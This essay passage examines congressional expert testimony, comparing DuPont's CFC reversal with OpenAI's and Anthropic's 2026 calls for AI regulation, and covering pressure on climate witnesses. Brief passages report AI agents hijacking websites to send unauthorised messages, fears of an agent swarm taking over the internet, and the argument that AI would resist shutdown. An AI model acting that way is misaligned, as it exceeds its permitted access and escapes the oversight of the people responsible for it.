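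Witness totals may hide what happened at a particular hearing. A committee can hold one evenly split hearing among many lopsided ones, and members and reporters may remember the split one. Republican strategists said a Senate hearing in July 2003, with two sceptics and one mainstream scientist, had reinforced the idea that climate science was still split. The same few people can also testify repeatedly. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat at the 2017 hearing, said the majority's three witnesses had appeared before Congress at least 20 times in ten years.

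Some contrarian witnesses had industry funding. In March 1995, in a state proceeding on electricity, the law firm Doherty, Rumble & Butler (1995) disclosed to Minnesota regulators that the Western Fuels Association, two other energy groups and the state of North Dakota were jointly sponsoring "our carbon dioxide witnesses". Western Fuels, a coal supplier, also paid for a newsletter that Michaels edited, and in 2006 a letter to other utilities disclosed that a Colorado power cooperative had given him $100,000. But when a Democratic congressman asked about undisclosed corporate funding, the University of Colorado investigated Pielke and found that he had never received any from fossil-fuel companies.

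Members would have learned little of this from the House's "Truth in Testimony" rule. Since 1997 it has required witnesses who do not represent a government to list recent federal grants and contracts. The House later added payments from foreign governments and any position as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. Witnesses need not disclose private grants or consulting fees, so the form lists a university scientist's National Science Foundation grant but not a coal company's payment. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

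### What a split panel does to an audience

In 2016, Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether people can correct for a presentation that makes expert opinion look evenly split. His participants read how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements about economic policy. Some saw only these counts, while others also read a comment from one economist on each side. Although the second group had seen the same counts, they perceived less agreement overall and distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts agreed and those on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

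Later experiments tested remedies, using climate change as the topic. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker found in 2017 that an article giving both sides equal room lowered readers' estimates of the scientific consensus. The effect disappeared when readers had first learned how such articles mislead. Megan Imundo and David Rapp reported in 2022 that a plain statement of where most experts stood also weakened the effect. Counts alone had not protected Koehler's participants, so it may matter that someone explains what the numbers mean. A chairman could do so in his opening statement, but is unlikely to if he assembled the panel to show disagreement.

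All these participants were ordinary readers, whereas members of Congress have staff who can look up an assessment, and many come to hearings with their minds made up. DeLay told a reporter in 1995 that his view of ozone came from "reading people like Fred Singer". Singer may have persuaded him, or DeLay may have read Singer because he already opposed the regulation.

### The case for hearing them

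Committees that heard only majority opinion would have missed some good witnesses. Hansen's confidence put him in the minority in 1988, and he turned out to be right. Watson, who spent much of 1995 answering sceptics, told another Rohrabacher hearing that November that "science only progresses when you get a wide range of views", according to AIP.

Outsiders have also found real mistakes. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic with a background in mining, noticed in 2007 that Hansen's institute had joined two sets of American temperature data incorrectly. The correction lowered American temperatures after 2000 by about 0.15°C, though it barely changed the global average. In 2018 Nicholas Lewis, another independent critic, found that a paper in *Nature* on the warming of the oceans had understated its uncertainty, and its authors later retracted it. Both men published calculations that the scientists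 could check, which a witness can't do in a five-minute statement.

A witness's funding does not refute his argument. DuPont had an obvious interest in 1975 but was right that nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. Funding is a reason to check a claim more carefully and to ask what the witness might have left out. Members without the time or training to check may reasonably give funding more weight than a specialist would.

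Curry and Baliunas made a more serious objection, that pressure on dissenters makes a consensus look larger than it is. Baliunas testified that people had discouraged her from research that might contradict the accepted theory of ozone loss, and Rohrabacher promised to look into it. A year later the House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996) announced a staff review that had found no credible evidence of misconduct in the hearings on ozone, climate and dioxin. The review came from the party opposed to Rohrabacher's, two weeks before an election. One witness it labelled "fringe" replied in an article for the Cato Institute that on dioxin he had only quoted or paraphrased the Environmental Protection Agency's official science advisers. Fay's testimony is better evidence than the review, because the CFC industry's scientists needed no protection from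 pressure to agree with environmentalists and had agreed anyway.

Pielke told the committee in 2017 that hearings are good at bringing out differences over policy but poorly suited to describing the state of a science. He suggested that members leave that to formal assessments and make sure the assessment panels include people with minority views.

### The Energy Department's five authors

In 2025 the American government commissioned an assessment from the minority alone. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, picked five authors: Curry, Christy, the physicist Steven Koonin, the economist Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, who works with Christy on the satellite record. In their report, published that July, they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the economic damage might be smaller than people commonly believe. The EPA cited the report when it proposed revoking its 2009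 finding on greenhouse gases.

Curry had asked in 2017 for panels "with diverse perspectives" that would map areas of disagreement, but the five authors had much the same perspective. In September 2025, more than 85 scientists led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp published a reply of over 400 pages, accusing the report of selective quotation and basic errors. Zeke Hausfather complained that the five had used a chart from his 2020 study of old projections to suggest that modellers exaggerate, but left out its finding that most of the projections were accurate. Michaels's choice of scenario A in 1998 had been misleading in a similar way. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine then reviewed the 2009 finding and concluded that it was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

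Two advocacy groups sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires groups that advise federal agencies to work in the open and be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The department dissolved its advisory group, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law. When the EPA revoked its finding the next month, it dropped the scientific argument. No comparable law applies to congressional hearings, so a chairman may invite whichever witnesses he likes.

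### Does the label fit AI?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within about thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and considers centralised control of AI "the biggest danger", according to TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state. Neither is a contrarian in the way Singer was, because neither rejects a finding on this question that most published specialists accept.

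The largest survey of the field comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2023. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen through human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though the first question already covered that outcome, so it cannot be more likely. Different respondents answered the two versions, but the gap suggests that many had no settled estimate.

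Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10 per cent chance "that this technology kills us all". That figure matches only the higher of the two median answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and both questions also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power. About 15 per cent of the researchers contacted replied, and those worried about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

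The answers also varied widely. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A panel with one witness on each side would represent the field fairly well on that question, but not on others. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a March 2025 report, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. An executive who promised that result from scaling would have been in the minority, though respondents may well have changed their minds since.

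Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, also from 2025, offers a partial explanation of the split. About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. So an expert on building AI may never have examined the main argument that it is dangerous. The argument could still be wrong, and people who know it well may have sought it out because they already found it convincing.

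A committee that seats Hinton opposite LeCun would reflect a real dispute but leave out a large middle group. About two-thirds of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

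## Companies that ask for regulation of their own products

Kevin Fay was a damaging witness in 1995 because the companies he represented had accepted the case against CFCs even though they stood to lose money. The largest of them, DuPont, argued for more than ten years that governments should wait to regulate CFCs, then asked for a worldwide limit in 1986 and a complete phase-out in 1988. AI companies have also gone from resisting rules to requesting them, and OpenAI has done so twice. Legislators have to decide whether such a request is a warning from the people who know the product best or a bid for commercial advantage, and it may well be both.

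### DuPont from 1975 to 1990

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but it did not specify who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. For the next eleven years the company held that the case for further controls was unproven.

DuPont explained this reasoning in a September 1986 statement by Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made its CFCs. The company had thought waiting was safe because it expected research to settle the question fairly quickly and the theory predicted only a slow loss of ozone. World production had also stopped growing after the restrictions on spray cans. Measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years, and computer models predicted no significant change for several decades.

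In 1986 Glas still saw no immediate danger, but he now expected the main uncertainties to last much longer, perhaps for decades. Production was growing again and had returned to its mid-1970s level. Every model predicted significant damage if emissions rose to three to five times the current level and stayed there, and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. DuPont therefore thought it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research continued.

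This is a reasonable argument. If damage builds up over a century, waiting three years for an answer does little harm, but waiting thirty years while emissions grow may do a great deal. However, Glas did not mention an awkward piece of evidence, the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported sixteen months earlier. The journal that printed his statement added a footnote directing readers to an account of the American expedition studying the hole. Glas also asked for very little, since he named no level for the limit and described dangers that came only from growth.

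The Montreal Protocol went further in 1987, requiring CFCs to be cut by half. Three senators then wrote to DuPont to remind it of its old promise. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to halt production because "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 24 March the company called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Company officials said they had changed their position because an international team of scientists had reported the week before that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3 per cent over some populated areas. DuPont's own analysis showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if every country obeyed the treaty. The company set no date for ending production but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration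 within five years.

DuPont also resisted when others proposed a date. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation, which cites a 2009 House committee report. Governments later chose January 1996. DuPont planned to stop at the end of 1994, eighteen months before the date it had called disruptive, but the EPA asked it to continue for another year so that drivers could still have their car air conditioners refilled.

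### Why DuPont changed its mind

New scientific findings explain DuPont's reversal in March 1988 well. Heckert refused before the scientists reported, and the company changed its position about a week after they did. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had served on their team, so the company had good reason to trust the result. But the findings do not explain why DuPont asked for a limit in September 1986, while insisting that current emissions posed no immediate hazard.

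James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont supported international controls because it expected to profit from them. Many firms made CFCs and sold them cheaply. Substitutes would cost more, and few companies could develop them. Hardly any customer would pay extra for a substitute while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Glas came close to saying this when he wrote that DuPont had identified alternatives by 1980, but that neither the market nor regulators had given it a reason to commercialise them. He added that with the right incentives, DuPont could sell them in volume in about five years.

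The profit explanation has weaknesses too. DuPont had largely stopped its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and in 1988 it still had to test its replacement refrigerants for toxicity and build the plants to make them. A company counting on a profitable new market might have welcomed an early deadline, unless it doubted that its factories would be ready. Substitutes may have mattered more because they made the loss of CFC sales bearable than because they promised a profit. DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but its CFC sales of $600 million a year were only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

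Fear of rules that applied only in the United States is the explanation for DuPont's position that best fits the events of 1986. Americans had already given up most CFC spray cans, while much of the world still used them. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate CFCs if it could reasonably expect harm, and the NRDC had sued to make it do so. A settlement required the agency to decide during 1987 whether to regulate. If the United States acted alone, European and Japanese producers could keep selling CFCs when DuPont could not. Glas cited "trade and economic equity questions" and said that only cooperation among countries would work. The threat of US-only rules remained in March 1988, when bills in Congress would have required deeper American cuts than the treaty did.

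There is much less evidence that DuPont feared lawsuits. Once its own analysts had predicted serious damage, a lawyer could have accused it of knowingly selling a harmful product and cited the old promise in court. But no patient with skin cancer could have proved that CFCs had caused it, or whose CFCs they were. Embarrassment is easier to document. The Los Angeles Times reported that people generally saw the senators' letter as an embarrassment to a company proud of its environmental reputation. DuPont officials denied that the letter had influenced them, but they skipped its instigator, Robert Stafford of Vermont, when they went around the Senate to share their news.

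DuPont probably acted in 1986 because of the threat of American rules, and in 1988 because of the new measurements. The prospect of selling substitutes made both steps cheaper for the company.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed that a federal agency license the most capable AI models. Eight days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then took the remark back within days. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that compulsory vetting before release would be "disastrous". The evidence that AI could be dangerous had not weakened in those two years, but a new administration was hostile to AI regulation and Congress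 was worried mainly about China.

OpenAI reversed its position again on 9 September 2026. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He asked Congress to adopt testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reports before it adjourned in December, but he named no federal bill. The company attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. Reuters had also just reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised messages. Officials had known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German site, and had kept quiet about it.

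OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day. It admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had lobbied against some. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them. The governor signed two of the bills that day, and both were mild, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). One directs a state agency to set criteria for independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire any. The other sets up a register of auditors by 2029.

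Anthropic had supported regulation more consistently, but it had not asked for a slowdown before its chief executive did so that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he was convinced by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and by the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies, and he noted that some forms of coordination are legally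 difficult without government support.

On 30 November, the two companies published further proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including models they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A much more capable model could not help build its successor until 60 to 90 days had passed. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of any model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

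In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To set thresholds, OpenAI would combine other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

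perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Companies split text into different units and test on different material, so their scores are hard to compare. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded this and also that perplexity misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. The article also notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In September Lehane had wanted voluntary standards to complement government oversight, but the November proposal relies on agreement among the companies and gives governments no specific role.

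### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Regulation can do this by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

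NDTV reports that critics close to the White House accuse the AI companies of lobbying for rules of this kind. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the same charge against Amodei's November proposals. He argued that regulation would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

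The companies reply that they want the rules to apply only to themselves and a few rivals. OpenAI says a national law should cover the few companies building the most powerful models, and that nobody should use it to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly argued that rules should exempt smaller companies that do not build the most advanced models.

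This is a good answer for most start-ups, but not for a company trying to reach the frontier. Even there, the cost of an audit is a weak objection, because anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford a $5 million audit. Amodei's waiting period might help a challenger, since it would hold back whoever had just built a much stronger model and give the others time to catch up. Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. If an agency must decide whether a newcomer's safeguards are adequate, and it learned what "adequate" means from OpenAI and Anthropic, it may favour companies that work as they do. OpenAI's exemption for open models is a separate problem, because an open model that crosses the threshold may be as dangerous as a closed one, and its maker can't recall the copies.

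However, a company's self-interest does not determine whether a rule is good. DuPont stood to gain from a ban on CFCs, but CFCs were in fact destroying ozone.

### Testing whether a company means it

Legislators can't inspect an executive's motives, but they can ask for promises specific enough that a breach would be clear. DuPont's 1975 promise was vague, though three senators still embarrassed the company with it in 1988. Altman and Brockman now say that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of what happens to them. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. As with DuPont, each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

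Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is more precise. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The period is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

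A company can make its views look good more easily in an essay than in its lobbying record. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour stricter AI laws, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 much of the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but Amodei now wants agencies that can block a model in advance. He also opposes two concessions that companies often seek in return for accepting regulation. He would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and he would not protect companies from lawsuits merely because they had complied. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, so they are evidence against the charge of regulatory capture.

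A sacrifice that a company makes before any law requires it is even stronger evidence, if outsiders can measure it. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Anthropic has moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It has also held back some releases and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

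Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the delay is probably real, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was partly meant to prevent theft of the model, which also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

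Kokotajlo suggested a test to senators that does not depend on anyone's account of a sacrifice. If companies are really slowing down, he said, the trend of progress towards automated AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic will bend downwards. By that standard there is little to see so far. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose that this pace continued for a year and that the delay stopped all progress for six weeks:

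2 × (52 − 6) / 52 ≈ 1.8

Even with the six-week delay, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far as it would in a year at the old pace. This overstates the effect of the delay, because smaller-scale research is continuing. METR made its estimate before the announcement, so the comparison shows only how small the delay is relative to the acceleration, not what Anthropic will do next.

Kokotajlo's test is better at exposing empty promises than at detecting regulatory capture, because the trend might bend if the companies slowed down together while keeping newcomers out. It might also bend because they ran short of chips or ideas. The companies hold most of the data, so the test works only if evaluators can see that data and publish what they find.

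### A substitute to sell

DuPont asked for an end to CFCs, which brought in about 2 per cent of its revenue, and hoped to sell the same customers a more expensive replacement. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI models for nearly all of their business, and neither has a substitute that would do the same work without the danger. A legislator might therefore reasonably take a request from them to limit the speed of AI development more seriously than DuPont's request.

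But slower development of frontier models might not reduce profits. The companies would still sell their existing models, and they could spend less on developing new ones. If they cut AI research to a tenth of their computing power, as Kokotajlo proposed, the share left for customers and safety work would rise from about half to nine-tenths. A company that did this alone would fall behind and might lose customers, but it might be better off if a law made every competitor do the same.

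The AI companies share DuPont's interest in rules that bind their rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

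## Pressure on witnesses from governments, committees and employers

Altman and Amodei decide for themselves what to tell legislators, but most expert witnesses work for someone else, and a government, a committee or an employer can make it hard for them to say what they think. In May 1989, for example, eleven months after James Hansen's famous testimony on global warming, the White House rewrote parts of his next statement.

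### Three changes to Hansen's text

Ernest Hollings, chairman of the Senate commerce committee, had invited Hansen to explain, at a hearing chaired by Senator Al Gore, what climate models could and could not show. Hansen planned to say that a warmer world would have worse droughts, heavier downpours and stronger storms. He sent his text to NASA, which needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews what agencies tell Congress. He received OMB's changes by fax on Friday 5 May. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen 2024), a draft chapter of his memoirs, gives the wording of the three changes he could not accept.

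| Hansen's text | OMB's change | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| His main conclusions were "very unlikely to change" as knowledge improved | A new paragraph calling the projected changes estimates from evolving models and "not as reliable predictions" | Takes back the conclusions he had just stated |
| Nothing on this point | A new sentence calling the shares of natural processes and human activities in the forcings "scientifically unknown" | Suggests that greenhouse gases might be rising largely for natural reasons |
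| "Many policy options" would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and make sense even without a greenhouse effect | "Any policy options" for slowing it "should make good economic and environmental sense" without counting the greenhouse effect | Turns a claim that worthwhile measures exist into a condition that every measure must meet |

The first change did the most damage. Hansen had separated local forecasts, which vary each time someone adjusts a model, from broad conclusions that follow from simple physics. A warmer surface evaporates more water, which dries out the land and gives storms more moisture to release. OMB's paragraph described the broad conclusions as if they were as unreliable as the local forecasts. Because it began "I must stress", readers would have thought the doubts were Hansen's own.

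Hansen told the senators that the sentence added in the second change was "scientifically correct", though he would not have written it. In 2007 he called it misleading. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody had an exact split between natural and human causes for every gas, but scientists already knew that carbon dioxide and methane were rising because of human emissions. Hansen got OMB to exempt CFCs, which have no natural source.

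The third change concerned policy. Suppose a measure costs $10 million, saves $8 million in fuel and prevents $5 million of climate damage. It is worth $3 million more than it costs, but it fails OMB's condition because the fuel savings alone do not pay for it.

In 1989 NASA headquarters told Hansen to accept changes to his testimony or not testify, according to his later House testimony, *Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science* (Hansen 2007). He accepted them, then faxed Senator Gore to suggest asking him about the first insertion. When Hansen had objected to similar editing in the mid-1980s, a NASA official told him that he could testify as a private citizen, and he did.

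### The hearing of 8 May and the administration's defence

Gore alerted the New York Times, which reported the editing of Hansen's statement on its front page on the morning of the hearing. Gore wanted to begin with the editing, but Hansen asked to present his science first. Gore then asked why Hansen's statement contradicted itself. According to the hearing record, *Climate Surprises* (Hansen 1989), Hansen answered that OMB had added the contradictory paragraph over his objection. When Gore accused the administration of being scared of the truth, Hansen interrupted to say "We have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion". Another witness, Jerry Mahlman, who ran a federal climate-modelling laboratory at Princeton, had put the odds of more extensive drought in the middle of continents at about two in three. Hansen thought such drought was much more likely than that.

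The White House said it had made the changes to show that not all scientists agreed with Hansen and that the administration had not yet decided which view to accept. The Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend* noted that OMB routinely reviewed officials' prepared testimony and that mandatory changes were not unusual. The practice dated back at least to the 1960s, when the Bureau of the Budget, OMB's predecessor, listed its purposes as helping the president form a position, telling Congress about that position, and giving every affected agency a say. OMB still asks agencies to submit testimony on legislation so that it is consistent with the president's policies (*Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, 2025).

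This is a good reason to review what officials say about policy. Without such reviews, senators could not tell whether a NASA employee calling for a carbon tax was speaking for the president. Hansen told Gore that he did not object to reviews of policy statements. But his text opened by saying that it did not necessarily represent NASA policy or a scientific consensus, so senators had no reason to mistake his view for the government's. If they needed to hear from a more doubtful scientist, they could question Mahlman, who was at the same table and could defend his own estimate of the odds.

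OMB was partly right about the science. Hansen acknowledged in 2007 that some other scientists had agreed with its edits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* argued in May 1989 that Hansen claimed more certainty than the models justified, but that OMB should not have altered his testimony. Three decades later, the IPCC was confident that heavy rain had become more frequent and intense over most of the land it could assess, but it found worse drought only in some regions.

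OMB (2025) tells officials who testify about the budget to answer every question frankly and completely, but not to volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the president's programme. Hansen's replies to Gore would arguably have satisfied this rule. Its weakness is that members of Congress have to know what to ask. Gore knew what to ask Hansen because Hansen had told him.

### What the publicity achieved

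On the day of the hearing, the White House withdrew an American plan to propose a climate convention at a meeting in Geneva. By Thursday it had reversed itself. John Sununu, the president's chief of staff, had called a convention premature, but he cabled the delegates to seek agreement on preparing for formal treaty talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Agrees to Negotiations on Global Warming*. On Friday President Bush said in a statement that he expected formal negotiations to follow (Bush Presidential Library, 1989).

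The row over Hansen's testimony probably hastened this change, but the administration had other reasons. The United States had been alone among the major Western economies in opposing treaty talks, and both the secretary of state and the head of the EPA favoured them. Gore called the new position a "small, timid, minuscule step forward" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to Host Global Warming Workshop*). It did not last. *Politics, Science Shift Bush Stand on Global Warming* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Bush's December proposal to negotiate a treaty at a conference in the United States reversed a position he had taken only six weeks before.

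The evening news led with the censorship, and the publicity did little for Hansen's scientific message. He had held up a one-watt Christmas tree bulb to show how much extra heat greenhouse gases were adding to each square metre of the planet, and people told him afterwards that the bulb made the problem look tiny.

A spokesman promised that nobody would retaliate against Hansen. Hansen had more trouble under President George W. Bush. In December 2005, after his institute reported record global temperatures, NASA's public affairs office demanded advance approval of his interviews and the institute's online posts, and someone warned him of "dire consequences". After Hansen told the New York Times, NASA's administrator publicly supported scientific openness. About a month later, NASA cut its earth science research budget by roughly 20 per cent. Hansen did not show that his complaint had caused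 the cut, but he told the House in 2007 that such power over budgets silences people, because scientists who speak out may lose their colleagues' funding.

Officials in that administration also edited testimony to a House committee by Thomas Karl, who ran the government's climate data centre. He had written that warming "is playing" a part in stronger hurricanes, and they changed this to "may play". The weaker verb was defensible at the time, but the committee wanted Karl's judgement, and the edit replaced it with the officials' own.

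### Oversight or pressure?

Congress pays for much of the research that witnesses cite, and it has a right to ask how they reached their results. A request is more likely to be oversight than pressure if an outside specialist would need the material to check the claim, and if the committee would ask the same of a witness whose conclusions it liked. Members of both parties have made demands that fail at least one of these tests.

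In June 2005 Joe Barton, the Texas Republican who chaired the House energy committee, and a colleague wrote to the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes. The three had reconstructed past temperatures from tree rings, ice cores and corals. Their graph, known as the "hockey stick", was nearly flat for centuries and rose sharply in the twentieth. Barton asked for their data, their computer code, an explanation of errors alleged by two critics, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, and a list of every source of research funding they had ever had. He gave them less than three weeks to respond.

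A specialist would need the data and code, but not a list of grants going back to the start of Mann's career. Barton also wrote to the National Science Foundation and the IPCC, but AIP's *Unprecedented* (2005) does not list the critics among the recipients. Henry Waxman, a Democrat on Barton's committee, called the demands burdensome and intrusive (Waxman, 2005). Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, said they seemed meant "to intimidate scientists rather than to learn from them". He suggested a balanced hearing or a review by the National Academy of Sciences instead.

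Both chairmen then commissioned reviews. Barton's came from a group led by the statistician Edward Wegman, whose *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* (2006) examined whether the critics were right. Boehlert's came from the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, which assessed all the evidence on past temperatures.

The main technical complaint concerned principal component analysis, a method that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation in many series of data. Analysts normally measure variation around each series' own long-term average, m. Mann's group had measured it around the average for 1902 to 1980, c. For a series of values x, this gives

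average of (x − c)² = ordinary variance + (m − c)²

The extra term is large for any series whose twentieth-century values differ from its earlier ones, so the method gave more weight to series shaped like hockey sticks.

Wegman's group found the criticisms "valid and compelling" and concluded that Mann's analysis could not support his claims about the hottest decade and year of the millennium, as quoted by Climate Audit, McIntyre's blog. The National Research Council also advised against the method, but found that it had little effect on the final graph. The council had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years and less confidence in reconstructions for 900 to 1600 (National Academies, *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years*, 2006). It considered it "plausible" that those decades were the warmest in a thousand years (RealClimate). *Surface Temperature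 Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (National Research Council 2006) put even less confidence in the claims about the hottest decade and year.

The two reviews' findings differed less than their sponsors' views did. Wegman testified that his group had not been asked to assess the reality of global warming, which was outside its expertise (DeSmog's *Edward J. Wegman*). In 2011 a journal cited plagiarism in retracting a paper based partly on his group's report, though the copied text did not affect the statistical argument. The scientists improved their methods, following the council's suggestions, and their main conclusion held. *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (Mann, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) found recent warmth unusual for at least 1,300 years, with or without tree-ring data.

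Karl faced pressure from Congress in 2015. That June he and his colleagues at NOAA reported that the supposed pause in global warming since about 1998 was largely an artefact of the data. Ships measure the sea as about 0.12°C warmer than buoys do, and buoys had been replacing ships. If buoys go from a tenth of all readings to half, the average falls by

0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.05°C

even though the sea has not cooled. Karl's group corrected for this. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, accused NOAA of altering data to suit the Obama administration, and in October he subpoenaed the data and the staff's internal communications. The data were already public. NOAA refused to hand over its scientists' deliberations, though it later released some messages from other officials.

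Zeke Hausfather and five colleagues checked NOAA's new ocean temperature record in 2017 without seeing any emails. They built separate records from buoys, satellites and floating robots, so they did not have to combine ship and buoy readings. All three agreed well with NOAA's new record, which showed the oceans warming by about 0.12°C a decade, compared with 0.07°C in the old one. In February 2017 a retired NOAA scientist, John Bates, complained that Karl had not followed the agency's archiving rules. Smith's committee presented the complaint as proof of manipulation, but Bates told reporters that nobody had tampered with the data.

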